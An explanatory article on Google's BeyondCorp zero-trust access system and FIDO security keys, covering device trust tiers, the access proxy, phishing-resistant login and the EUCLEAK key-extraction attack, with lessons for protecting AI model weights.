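# Zero-trust access and hardware security keys: why Google's staff kept them, and what that means for access to AI model weights

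## What did Google replace, and with what?

During the 2010s, Google stopped treating its office network as safe and moved its internal applications onto the public internet, behind a gateway that checks both the user and the device on every request. Google calls this system BeyondCorp. Zero-trust access is the general name for this approach of granting each request based on evidence about the user and device, never because it comes from a trusted network. In the same decade, Google also gave its staff security keys, which are small hardware devices that confirm a login and that an attacker cannot exploit through a fake website.

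Controls this strict usually take effort to follow, so people are tempted to work around them. People with a deadline share logins, copy files to a machine that the rule does not cover, or leave a session open all week. Google's engineers had the skill to build much better workarounds, but staff largely kept both controls. A company spokesperson told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that by July 2018 security keys formed the basis of all account access at Google, which then had more than 85,000 employees.

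Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a similar problem with model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but it can't take back copied weights or stop them from working.

### The old model and how it failed

For years Google protected its internal applications the way nearly every company did. A firewall filtered traffic between the company and the internet to keep strangers out. Devices connected to the office network behind it, called a privileged network, could reach internal servers directly. Employees at home or in a hotel used a VPN (virtual private network), a program that opens an encrypted tunnel to the office and gives a distant laptop the same access as one at a desk there. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, the first of Google's papers on the new design,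 compared the old arrangement to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and a single guarded gate.

Google's internal applications were fairly modern. Google (2019) explained in an October post on its security blog that most ran in a browser, on much the same architecture as its public services, but staff could open them only from corporate office networks. Their design gave Google an advantage that many organizations lack. In many cases, moving an application to the new system took little more than changing its entry in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses.

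To log in, employees entered a password and then a one-time code. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the codes came from a phone app, Google Authenticator, but the app was only one source. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, drew on the company's own login records, in which the most common source was a USB device that acted as a keyboard and typed the code into the form at a touch. The device saved users from copying digits, but the code would still work for anyone who submitted it in time.

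The perimeter failed as soon as an attacker had a foothold inside it. If an engineer opens a malicious page and malware takes over the laptop, the intruder is already on the privileged network. Servers there accept connections from the laptop because of its location, so the intruder can try one after another until one gives access to something valuable. Ward and Beyer concluded that companies should assume an internal network to be "as fraught with danger as the public Internet" and build their applications accordingly.

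The network perimeter was also getting harder to define. In a June account of why it adopted BeyondCorp, Google (2019) noted that people regularly brought vulnerable and compromised laptops and phones inside the perimeter, and that VPN connections extended it further. Some corporate services had moved to outside cloud providers and were no longer inside it.

A fake login page could defeat one-time codes by relaying them to the real site before they expired. The attacker sends an employee a link to a page that looks like the company's login. When the employee types the password, the attacker's server immediately passes it to the real site, which prompts for a code. The fake page then shows the same prompt. The employee expects this and enters the code, which the attacker's server submits to the real site. The real site then sends that server a session cookie, a token that stands in for the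 login until it expires.

Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. A 2012 comparison of login methods by Joseph Bonneau and colleagues had rated codes as resistant to phishing because it assumed that relaying them in real time was hard. Lang and colleagues rated the codes lower, citing a phishing campaign from Iran that the research group Citizen Lab had described in 2015. Their argument was stronger, since attackers were by then relaying codes in real time.

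The weaknesses could also compound. If a VPN accepts a password and a code, an attacker who phishes both from one employee can get onto the privileged network without installing malware on an employee's machine.

### Operation Aurora and the start of BeyondCorp

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate infrastructure that it traced to China. Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010), published on 12 January, that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a primary goal was access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It reported that the attackers had mostly failed at this. They appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation, but no message text. According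 to the case summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora*, the security company McAfee thought the main target was source code. Ellis (2019) recalled in *9 Years After* that the name Operation Aurora came later, and described the attack as a shock to organizations that had known such threats only as rumor.

Google's statement also reported that, separately from the intrusion, outsiders had routinely entered the Gmail accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders had most likely used phishing or malware on the victims' own computers, without breaching Google. The victims were users, not staff, but within a few weeks Google had seen both an intruder in its corporate systems and accounts compromised without any such intrusion.

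Google linked BeyondCorp to Aurora in a later guide to zero trust, writing that it had recognized the need for a new approach in 2009, after the attack. But Google did not explain in 2010 how the intruders had moved around once inside, and neither Ward and Beyer nor the June 2019 account mentions Aurora by name. The attack plausibly prompted BeyondCorp, but none of these accounts shows that BeyondCorp would have stopped it.

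The sources also differ on when the project began. In *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, Saltonstall (2017), a technical director at Google, dated the "massive project" to rethink remote access to 2010. The June 2019 account gives a different year: "By 2011, it became clear to Google that this model was problematic". The dates are consistent if the attack came to light in December 2009, work on an alternative began in 2010, and Google had decided by 2011 that the old model was inadequate. Because "by 2011" allows for an earlier start, 2010 is the better date for the project.

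Google had both productivity and security reasons for replacing its VPN, and its June 2019 account put productivity first. More staff were working from homes, hotels and buses, and had to start the VPN each time, which was tolerable on a laptop but worse on a phone or tablet. Contractors worked in Google's offices but needed only a few of its internal resources. Google described the mission as having every employee "work successfully from untrusted networks" on a variety of devices without a VPN.

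This account deserves some suspicion because Google wrote it years afterwards and had a commercial interest in it. According to Saltonstall, the company began offering parts of BeyondCorp to other organizations in March 2017, and it later sold a full product, announced in Google Cloud's *BeyondCorp Enterprise*. However, earlier evidence supports the account. Ward and Beyer reported in 2014 that access from home and from the office felt effectively identical, apart from possible network delay, so convenience was part of the design well before Google had a product to advertise. Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* states the combined aim most plainly: Google expected attackers to obtain some employees' credentials from time to time, and wanted extra layers of defense that would not interfere with work.

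### What took their place

With BeyondCorp, Google stopped giving devices extra access for being on the office network. It installed a new network in its buildings that connects to the internet and a few basic services, with strict limits on anything else, so a laptop at an office desk has roughly the same access as one in a coffee shop. From either place, employees reach internal applications through an access proxy, an internet-facing gateway that checks each request separately before passing it on. The check covers both the user and the device, including the device's trust tier, a level Google assigns based on the device's recorded state.

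The security key replaced the one-time code. At login, the employee touches the key, which signs a challenge from the website. An impostor site can't use that signature. Staff in the deployment that Lang and colleagues measured still typed a password first, although KrebsOnSecurity described the keys as replacing passwords too.

The two rollouts overlapped but kept separate schedules:

- December 2009: Google detects the Aurora intrusion, and discloses it the following month.
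- 2010: Work on BeyondCorp begins.
- 2013: Monsch and Wagener, in *Enterprise Architecture Beyond the Perimeter*, give an early public talk on the design, citing a more mobile workforce and widespread attacks on users' machines.
- Mid-2014 to late 2015: Most of the company switches from one-time codes to security keys. Lang and colleagues put the deployment at more than 50,000 employees.
- December 2014: Ward and Beyer report that the majority of work processes qualify for BeyondCorp, with the move of staff well under way.
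- Early 2017: Google starts to require security keys of all employees.
- Summer 2017: Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, describe a change of policy under which Google, site by site, puts devices on the unprivileged network by default.
- July 2018: Google tells KrebsOnSecurity that it has had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it introduced the keys.
- October 2021: Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* describes BeyondCorp as in daily use by most of the company's staff.
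- June 2023: Gonçalves (2023), in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*, reports that Google has moved its employees off the privileged network, though some specialized work still runs over a VPN.

Google took less than three years to go from the first months of that switch to requiring keys universally. The network change took about thirteen years, and some work remained in 2023. Part of the reason is that a key replaces one step in a login, whereas a privileged network may support many old programs that nobody has listed. There is little evidence about Google's current use of the keys beyond an undated customer page on which Yubico, a manufacturer, says Google protects its employees with them.

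### Authentication, authorization, exceptions and workarounds

Peck and colleagues distinguish authentication, which identifies the user and device behind a request, from authorization, which verifies that this user on this device may have what was requested. Ward and Beyer give the example of Google's system for tracking software bugs, which the company can restrict to full-time engineers using engineering machines. Under that rule, a member of the finance team who logs in with a valid password and security key still can't open it. Google can also set rules within an application, such as stricter requirements for changing a bug report than for reading one.

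A security key helps only with authentication. It makes it much harder for a stranger to log in as an employee, but it does not affect authorization, which determines what that employee can open after logging in. BeyondCorp handles both. Under the old perimeter model, much of authorization depended on whether someone was on the internal network, which worked badly because it gave everyone inside the same access.

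An exception is an approved departure from a control, and a workaround is an unapproved way of getting work done despite one. Google granted exceptions during the migration. Ward and Beyer describe how an employee who depended on a program that could not yet run under BeyondCorp could find it on a list of known problem cases and, with approval, delay the move. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) adds that Google's systems attached an owner and an expiry date to any exception a service needed. A private relay that the same employee set up through a forgotten office computer would have been a workaround, with no owner and no expiry date.

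A company can count its exceptions, because somebody had to ask for each one, but even a low count doesn't include people who never asked. Someone has to look for workarounds to find them. At Google, Osborn and colleagues examined existing work processes partly to find those that let users get round restrictions already in force. Peck and colleagues found unauthorized traffic in samples from the company's routers, but did not report how much. Their paper also uses "workarounds" for temporary fixes that support technicians wrote into the internal help pages, but the company approved those, so they are not workarounds in the sense used here.

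## How does BeyondCorp decide who may open what?

BeyondCorp passes a request to an internal application only if three conditions hold. The device's trust tier must meet the application's minimum tier, the user must have permission to open the application, and the request must satisfy any conditions checked at that moment, such as a fresh second factor. A senior engineer with every permission therefore can't open a sensitive application from a laptop that has fallen behind on updates.

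### One request, from laptop to application

Ward and Beyer traced a request to Google's code review application, where engineers comment on each other's code before it is submitted. The application's owner had written a rule limiting access to full-time and part-time engineers using managed devices, which Google bought and maintained. Both the engineer and the device also needed the highest level of trust. Without this rule, a default would have admitted any full-time employee with a managed device.

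Suppose an engineer opens the application on a company laptop in a coffee shop:

1. The application's public address leads to the access proxy. The laptop connects to the proxy and presents its device certificate, a digital file that identifies that one machine.
2. The proxy doesn't recognize the user, so it redirects the browser to a central login system that serves all of Google's internal applications.
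3. The engineer enters a password and a second factor, such as a security key. The login system issues a short-lived token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
4. The proxy now has the certificate, which identifies the device, and the token, which identifies the user.
5. The access control engine, the component that applies the rules, checks that the user is in the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level. It also checks that the device is a managed one in good standing and has a sufficient trust tier.
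6. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to one of the application's servers. If any check fails, the proxy refuses it.

The engine repeats step 5 for every request. If the laptop loses its trust tier while the engineer is reading a file, the next file will not open, even though the engineer is still logged in.

In a Google building, the laptop first presents the same certificate to the office network, which assigns the laptop to the unprivileged network. A device without a valid certificate is assigned to a guest or repair network.

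BeyondCorp checks users against databases that follow Google's personnel records, so a change of job changes what a person can open. Users also have a trust level, which can change if, for example, they log in from a new location.

*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear et al., 2016) describes how Google organizes its access rules. Global rules apply to every application, such as one that bars low-tier devices from submitting source code. Rules for a single application usually concern the user, such as one that admits a particular group of vendors. The engine works down the list and applies the first rule that matches. A rule near the top denies all access to members of a special group, so Google can shut a person out of every application by adding them to that group.

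Because every request passes through the same checks, Google can also react quickly to a new threat. When a flaw emerged in third-party plugins that shipped with its Chrome browser, Google added a high-priority rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

The proxy can't make every decision, so Cittadini and colleagues recommended that the application handle the most detailed checks, such as whether a particular user may change a particular entry. The proxy sends the application the device's trust tier, and the application can show less detail to a less trusted device.

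This arrangement would be dangerous if an intruder could impersonate the proxy. The proxy and the application therefore authenticate each other and encrypt the traffic between them. The proxy also removes the user's login credential before forwarding a request, so the application can't use that credential to send its own requests through the proxy.

### What the device inventory contains

The device checks depend on the device inventory, a constantly updated record of every machine that Google manages. In August 2019 Google said it managed several hundred thousand workstations, laptops and mobile devices. Osborn and colleagues reported in 2016 that the inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day.

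BeyondCorp's device inventory holds two types of data. Software generates observed data, which change constantly and include a laptop's operating system version, installed programs and latest security scan results. IT staff maintain prescribed data, which rarely change and include the laptop's assigned owner and the people allowed to use it.

Google needs both the prescribed record, which establishes that a laptop belongs to the company and who should have it, and the observed data, which show the laptop's condition. Google also compares sources to find conflicts, because any one of them may be wrong.

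The sources are difficult to match because they identify the same laptop in different ways. The purchasing system may list it by asset tag and serial number, while the disk encryption system lists the hard drive's serial number. The certificate system has the certificate's fingerprint, and the network equipment has the network card's address. Nothing connects these records until a program on the laptop reports several of the identifiers together. Repairs make matching harder because technicians replace drives and motherboards and sometimes move parts between machines.

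### From records to a trust tier

A component called the Trust Inferer uses these records to assign a trust tier. In 2016 it used dozens of fields. In an example from Osborn and colleagues, a high tier might require an encrypted device, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source.

By 2019 Google described the requirements as a hierarchy of rules, with a separate set for each type of operating system. One rule for basic access checks that the device runs an approved version of its operating system. The highest tier adds rules, including checks for encryption and the latest security patches.

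The Trust Inferer recalculates a device's tier whenever its record changes. It also recalculates when an expected update fails to arrive, so a laptop can't keep a high tier by not reporting.

Because the system works out the tier in advance, the proxy only has to look it up when a request arrives. This also lets Google restrict a device's access even while it is switched off. After the discovery of Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android, Google denied access to phones that might have the flaw without waiting for them to make a request. A change of tier usually reached the proxy in less than a second, but some sources could not send updates, so Google had to query them periodically, and their changes could take several minutes.

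The access rule includes live conditions because a tier calculated beforehand can't cover facts that don't exist until the request arrives. An application may require the user to present a second factor at that moment, or the engine may restrict requests from internet addresses with a record of malicious activity.

### One laptop in four conditions

In this example, an engineer always has permission to use three services, but access also depends on the engineer's laptop. The code review application requires the highest tier, and an internal knowledge base requires a middle tier. A repair service, which supplies patches and management software, requires only that Google recognize the laptop as its own and in good standing. These minimum tiers are illustrative, but the consequences follow the examples from Osborn and colleagues.

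| Condition of the laptop | Code review | Knowledge base | Repair service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully patched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing a minor patch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing a critical patch | No | No | Yes |
| Reported stolen | No | No | No |

The second row applies only after a grace period. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) explains that Google gives users time to install a non-critical patch before reducing their access. During that time, the laptop can still open the code review application.

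A laptop missing a critical patch needs access to the repair service to recover. King and colleagues call a device "Identified" if the inventory lists it as in good standing but it is not trusted. Such a device can reach the part of Google's software store that holds repair tools. The laptop installs the missing patch, reports its new condition and regains its tier. Google notifies the owner of the downgrade and explains how to fix the problem.

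A stolen laptop loses access to everything, including the repair service, but only after someone reports the theft. To encourage prompt reports, Google does not replace the laptop until the employee has reported it stolen. Until then, the laptop may still be on its highest tier, and the login is the thief's main obstacle.

### Why a certificate does not prove trust

A certificate ties a device's identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. A laptop keeps the private key and proves it has the key each time it connects, without revealing it. If the private key is in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to protect keys, an attacker can't copy the laptop's identity to another machine. The phones that Cittadini and colleagues described instead use identifiers supplied by their operating systems.

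The certificate identifies the connecting machine but doesn't show its current condition, since a laptop keeps its certificate even after it misses a patch or picks up malware.

Google originally treated certificates as proof of trust, issuing them only to devices that met its security requirements. In September 2019 Google explained why this worked badly. If certificates lasted a year, a new requirement could take up to a year to reach every device. Monthly or daily certificates would have shortened the delay, but users and support staff would have had to renew them far more often. When a device fell short, Google could only revoke its certificate, which cut off all access even if the fault was small.

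Google also couldn't use certificates to control access to the software that secured new laptops, because a laptop had to be secure before it could get a certificate. Google would have needed another system just for setting up machines.

Google solved this by using the certificate only to find the device's record in the inventory. The Trust Inferer can then change the device's tier at any time without changing the certificate. This shift had begun by 2014, when Ward and Beyer wrote that a certificate did not grant access by itself. However, a device still had to pass security checks at that time to get or renew a certificate.

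Separating identity from trust also limits the damage from a stolen certificate. If a certificate appears on a second machine, that machine's other identifiers will not match the record, and the system lowers the tier. Google decided not to revoke certificates, and instead lowers a device's tier if it suspects that someone has stolen the device's private key.

An attacker who stole the master key that Google uses to issue certificates could not gain access just by creating new ones, because a new certificate is not trusted until the inventory contains a properly catalogued device to match it. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledged that moving a device to a lower tier may take longer to reach the proxy than a certificate revocation would. They thought engineers could solve this by giving urgent changes a faster route.

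The more Google trusts a device, the sooner its login credentials also expire. A device on a high tier can reach more sensitive data, so a thief or passer-by who finds it unlocked could do more harm. Google therefore checks more often that the right user is present. A high tier also has tighter deadlines, and may require the latest operating system update within a few business days. Osborn and colleagues recommended giving each device the lowest tier that its user's work requires, which keeps interruptions and support costs down.

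### From four tiers to three

Google's original certificate system had only two tiers, trusted and untrusted. Google wanted more but didn't know how many it needed, and it started with four. Devices on the lowest tier could open only public data, and devices on the highest had the widest access to internal systems. The two middle tiers let system owners open less sensitive parts of a system to less trusted devices while reserving sensitive actions for the highest tier.

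Security engineers liked this design, but other employees couldn't work out which tier they needed to reach all the systems they used. Choosing correctly required knowing the minimum tier of each system, and sometimes of separate parts of a system. Google concluded that the extra middle tier caused "intense confusion without much benefit" and removed it. By September 2019, the vast majority of devices were in one of three tiers: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access.

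The simpler system is less precise. If an application is too sensitive for Basic Access but doesn't need every protection of the highest tier, its owner must still choose the highest, so some employees face stricter controls than their work requires. Google considered this worthwhile and said that reducing confusion was key to successful adoption. It also sets extra conditions on devices that access its most sensitive systems, but these rarely confuse anyone because few people use those systems.

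Employees also have some choice over their device's tier. A higher tier gives access to more corporate data but puts more restrictions on how the machine is set up, so someone who doesn't need sensitive data can choose a lower tier to have more control over the machine. Some jobs allow less choice. Under the rule in Ward and Beyer's example, an engineer who needs the code review application has to use a device on the highest tier.

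### When the records or the rules are wrong

A system that relies on its inventory will shut out a healthy laptop if the laptop's record is wrong. Staff mistype serial numbers or leave out information when new equipment arrives. Repairs also often introduce errors. One record can end up with data from two laptops, and someone may have to inspect the machines by hand to separate the data.

In August 2019, Google also reported that the number printed on a device or its box may differ from the one stored in its electronics. Serial numbers that should have been unique sometimes appeared twice. Duplicates were especially likely with virtual desktops, which are simulated computers running on a server, because users could choose the identifiers themselves.

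Even an error rate of one record in a thousand would affect 300 machines in a fleet of 300,000. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed. Neither they nor Google's 2019 posts give figures for how often devices wrongly lost access, so it's hard to judge how well the remedies worked.

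Google audited its whole fleet before introducing BeyondCorp and has continued with smaller audits. It replaced much of the manual data entry with barcode scans and digital lists of deliveries. A new device can't receive its operating system until its inventory record is correct, which catches many errors before an employee gets the machine. Google also runs invented records through the live system. Engineers know which tier each one should receive, so a wrong result reveals a fault. Osborn and colleagues reported that better inventory data also increased the share of machines with the latest security patches.

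A faulty rule can do more damage than a faulty record because it affects every device it covers. Rule changes take effect quickly, which lets Google respond to an attack. But if an engineer enters the wrong version number in a rule about operating systems, thousands of healthy laptops could lose their tier almost at once.

Google's main precaution is to monitor a rule's effect before enforcing it. Before requiring a newer version of Chrome, for example, it counts the users who would lose trusted status. Dashboards track the effect over 30-day periods. Engineers can then start by applying the rule to a small part of the fleet. King and colleagues described choosing test groups that were likely to run into trouble. For example, Google might try a new program for monitoring USB devices on hardware engineers, who often use unusual USB equipment and so would expose problems that are rarer elsewhere.

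Once Google enforces a rule, a device that breaks it keeps its tier for a fixed grace period, and a pop-up message warns the user and links to instructions. In an emergency, Google can also apply a grace period to the whole fleet, so that people can continue working while engineers correct a bad rule. Google can grant exceptions to a smaller number of people whose work conflicts with a rule, such as developers who need an old version of Android.

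Grace periods weaken security, because a device with a known fault keeps its access until the period ends. The delay is reasonable for a minor patch but not for a flaw that attackers are already using. For the Chrome plugins, Google sent users straight to the update page.

Mistakes can also make access too broad. Google lets application owners write some of their own rules, since one central team couldn't handle them all. Cittadini and colleagues found that tests usually caught obvious errors but that some logic errors still reached the live system. Errors that grant too much access may be harder to notice than lockouts, because engineers who lose access complain quickly, but few people report access they shouldn't have. Google recommended alarms for when too many machines suddenly gain or lose trust, but such an alarm could miss a bad rule for a single application. Cittadini and colleagues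 stressed that engineers must be able to reverse a rule quickly.

A failure of BeyondCorp could lock out the people who repair it. Google therefore lets a very small group of staff replay a log of inventory changes to restore an earlier, correct state. It also built ways to repair the access proxy without going through it.

### NIST's definition and current practice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a general description of this approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on the assumption that the network is already compromised. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires.

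NIST divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and a policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource. Google's access control engine corresponds to the policy engine, and its access proxy is an enforcement point. Google's login system does part of the policy administrator's job by issuing tokens, and the proxy does part by forwarding or refusing requests.

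Rose and colleagues compare the enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint to explain why its position matters. Passengers who have passed the checkpoint mix freely in the boarding area, where the airport treats everyone as trusted. With a privileged network, the trusted area covered the whole company. NIST advises organizations to make this area as small as possible by moving the enforcement point closer to each resource, much as Google did by putting a proxy in front of its applications.

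BeyondCorp is stricter than NIST requires in one respect, because Google's engine checks every request. NIST's definition includes the words "per-request", but its more detailed principles allow an organization to grant access for a whole session, based on a check made "sometime recently".

NIST also distinguishes systems that require every condition to hold from systems that add up a score. BeyondCorp's access rule is the first type, so a strong login can't make up for a badly maintained laptop, as it might in a scoring system. NIST prefers systems that also consider a user's recent behavior. Its example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. A rule based on trust tiers and permissions would allow this if the officer's laptop was in good condition.

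Other organizations can now buy much of what Google had to build. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), Borchert, Howell and colleagues worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems in a NIST laboratory. One used Google's Chrome Enterprise Premium as its policy engine. They recommended starting with BeyondCorp's two foundations, a reliable way to identify users and a way to check the health of their devices.

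Organizations still face the inventory problem that Google had. Borchert and colleagues listed the lack of an adequate record of equipment and applications among the main obstacles, and recommended compiling one as the first step.

Borchert and colleagues also found a difficulty that Google's central design largely avoids. A company that combines products from several suppliers may have several policy engines, each with its own rules and its own information about devices. In one of the example systems, Microsoft's device management software could report a laptop's failed check to a tool from the security company Forescout, but the tool could not send information back. If Forescout's tool found the fault, Microsoft's login system might have no way to get that information and block the laptop. Borchert's team advised organizations to record every access rule and the product that contains it.

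## How does a security key stop phishing?

A security key creates a different pair of cryptographic keys for each website and uses a pair only when the browser reports that the user is on the matching site. An employee fooled by a look-alike page can follow all its instructions and still not produce a login that the real site accepts. BeyondCorp relies on this because rules about what an engineer may open provide little protection if a stranger can log in as that engineer.

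Only the device can use the private key in each pair, and the website keeps the public key. The device signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Creating a valid signature should require the private key.

### From registration to login

An employee has to register the key once with each site. Lang and colleagues set out the exchange between the website, the browser and the key:

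1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser puts the challenge in a record called the client data, along with details of its connection to the site. It sends the key a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes. It also sends the site's web origin, the part of the address that identifies the site.
3. The employee touches the key, which generates a new key pair for that origin.
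4. The key returns the public key, a key handle that identifies the pair, and a certificate from the manufacturer. It also returns a signature that covers the origin, the hash, the public key and the handle.
5. The site checks the signature and saves the public key and handle with the employee's account.

At each later login, the employee enters a password and the exchange continues:

1. The site sends a new challenge and the saved handle.
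2. The browser sends the key the handle, a hash of the new client data, and the origin of the page that is open.
3. The key uses the handle to retrieve the private key and the origin it belongs to. If that origin differs from the one the browser sent, the key refuses to sign.
4. If the origins match, the employee touches the key. The key adds one to a counter, then signs the origin, the hash, the new count and a record of the touch.
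5. The site checks the signature with the saved public key. It also checks that the client data match its own request and that the count has gone up. If everything is correct, it logs the employee in and issues a session cookie.

The touch is a user-presence test. It shows that somebody is at the computer, but doesn't identify them. Some keys have a touch sensor, others have a button, and one key works only for a short time after the user plugs it in. Without this test, malware on a laptop could use a key left in the USB port at any time. A site can also require a touch for particular actions, such as payments above $1,000.

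But the key has no screen, so the employee can't see what a touch approves. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that a clever attacker could change a payment amount before the user confirmed it.

The counter helps a site detect a copied key. Suppose the count is 500 when a thief makes a copy. The thief logs in, and the site records 501. When the employee next logs in, the original key also sends 501. Each login should send a higher number than the last, so the site can detect the problem. By then the thief has already been in the account, so the counter limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

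### The same attack against a code and a key

Suppose an engineer receives an email about an expiring password and follows the link to a fake login page. The engineer doesn't notice that the page's address differs from the real one by a single letter, as in Lang and colleagues' example of "bamk" for "bank".

The attack succeeds against a one-time code because the attacker's server relays the password and then the code to the real site. The code contains nothing about the page where the engineer typed it, so the real site accepts it.

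With a security key, the attack starts the same way. The attacker's server submits the password, and the real site replies with a challenge and the engineer's key handle. The fake page passes both to the engineer's browser, which adds the origin of the open page, in this case the fake site's. The handle belongs to a different origin, so the key does not sign. It returns the same error as for an unknown handle, so the attacker can't learn that the handle is valid elsewhere.

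The attacker could try other ways to get a usable signature:

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Have the engineer register the key with the fake site, then request a signature | The key signs with a new pair, for the wrong origin, and the real site has a different public key |
| Submit a signature from an earlier login | It answers an old challenge |
| Claim the real site's origin in the fake page's code | The browser supplies the origin, and the page can't change it |
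| Intercept traffic to the real address using a forged site certificate | The origin matches, but the client data can reveal that the browser and the site are on different encrypted connections |

The last defense works only when the browser and the site both support it. Lang and colleagues included the connection's identifier in the client data "when possible".

These checks work even if the engineer notices nothing. Lang and colleagues assumed that most users would fall for a convincing fake site and type their passwords into it. The engineer might touch the key several times, puzzled that the login isn't working, but touching it wouldn't change the origin. Training staff to read addresses carefully may still protect their passwords, but the second factor no longer depends on that training.

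The attacker still gets the password, and may then try the account recovery process or steal a session cookie after a genuine login.

### How one key serves any number of sites

A security key has little memory, yet an employee may register it with hundreds of sites. Lang and colleagues solved this with key wrapping, in which the device encrypts each private key and gives the result, called the key handle, to the website to store.

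In this version, the device has two secret keys that it never shares. It encrypts the site's origin with one, mixes the result with the new private key, and encrypts the mixture with the other to make the handle. At login, the device reverses the process and compares the origin inside the handle with the one from the browser. Someone who steals the website's database gets the handles but can't decrypt them without the device's secret keys.

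Lang and colleagues also considered storing private keys in a numbered list on the device. Users would have had to keep track of the remaining space, and a handle that was a key's position on the list would have revealed how many accounts the user had. Wrapping avoids both problems. Manufacturers can choose either method under the standard.

Creating a new key pair for each site also protects privacy. Two websites that compare records will find different public keys and handles, so they can't use these to link a person's accounts.

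### How an employer accepts only approved keys

An employer may want its staff to use only certain models of security key, because a cheap or counterfeit one might protect its private keys badly. The employer can enforce this using the certificate from step 4 of registration. The manufacturer puts an attestation key in each device, and the device uses it to sign the new public key. The employer's login system can then check that signature and the certificate to confirm that the new key pair comes from a genuine device of an approved model.

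If every device had its own attestation key, websites could use it to track people. Lang and colleagues therefore recommended that each batch of devices share a key. A website can then identify the batch but not the individual device, and an employer can reject a batch if it has a flaw.

Lang and colleagues considered two alternatives for confirming a device's origin anonymously. The first was an outside service, but it would have had to be available at all times and would have learned the identities of many users. The second was a more advanced cryptographic method that needed no such service, but one implementation took about 16.5 seconds on a smart card, and they wanted registration to take about one second.

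Attestation does not identify the person holding the device. If an attacker with an employee's password can register a new key, they can pass attestation with a genuine key of an approved model. So the employer still needs to control who can add a key to an account.

### From U2F to passkeys

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, standardized the 2016 design as Universal Second Factor (U2F). A U2F key adds a second step after a password. FIDO2, the successor to U2F, also allows a key to replace the password. Yubico's *Future-proofing authentication* describes the development from U2F to FIDO2 and then to passkeys.

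FIDO2 combines WebAuthn, the standard that lets a website request a credential through the browser, with a second protocol that connects the browser to a separate device such as a security key. WebAuthn ties a credential to a domain name, so one credential can serve several parts of a company's site. The browser still records the full origin in the client data so the site can check it.

When users sign in without a password, touching the key isn't enough, because a thief could touch a stolen key. FIDO2 therefore adds user verification, in which the device checks a PIN or fingerprint before it signs. The PIN goes to the device, not the website, and an attacker who learns it still needs the device.

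A passkey is a credential of this kind. Some passkeys let people log in without typing a username. Without a username, the site can't look up which handle to send, so the device has to store the credential itself, which takes up some of its limited memory. Landian News' *YubiKey to Release New Firmware, But Existing Keys Won't Be Supported* reported that the 2024 YubiKeys can store 100 of these credentials.

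### Which passkeys suit privileged staff?

A device-bound passkey stays on one security key, phone or laptop. A password manager or phone company copies a synced passkey to all of a user's devices. Both resist phishing because the software checks the site's domain. They differ in how an attacker could get a copy and what happens when the user loses a device.

Synced passkeys are more convenient because an employee who loses a phone can get the same passkeys on a new one by signing in to the syncing service. But an attacker who takes over that account, or compromises any of the synced devices, may also get them. Syncing also makes it harder for the employer to enforce a rule about approved hardware, since software can copy a passkey to a family tablet.

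An attacker has to steal a security key or defeat its chip to get the device-bound passkey stored on it. But a lost key can't be restored, so each employee needs a backup key that is already registered.

For most accounts, synced passkeys are a reasonable choice and much better than codes. Staff who can reach something as valuable as model weights should use device-bound passkeys on employer-approved security keys. A determined attacker would have good reason to target their personal accounts. Few people have this access, so supplying spares costs little.

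OpenAI has made a similar choice for some outside users. It requires hardware-backed passkeys for ChatGPT accounts in its Trusted Access for Cyber program, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* (Chong, 2026). Chong was writing for Yubico, which sells the hardware.

### The first assumption: the chip keeps its secret

A security key protects an account only if nobody can extract the private key from its chip. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) showed how to extract the private key from the YubiKey 5 series, probably the most widely used security keys. Roche works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips.

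The attack exploits how the chip calculates a signature. FIDO keys use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), in which a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The chip chooses a secret random number *k*, derives *r* from it, and calculates:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *N* is a fixed public number. "Mod *N*" means that the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. An observer of one login can know everything in the equation except *k* and *d*. If the observer also learns *k*, simple rearrangement gives the private key:

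*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

The chip therefore has to keep *k* completely secret. But the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, supplied a library for these calculations, and the time it took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved. Roche held a probe close to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions and used the timing differences to recover *k*.

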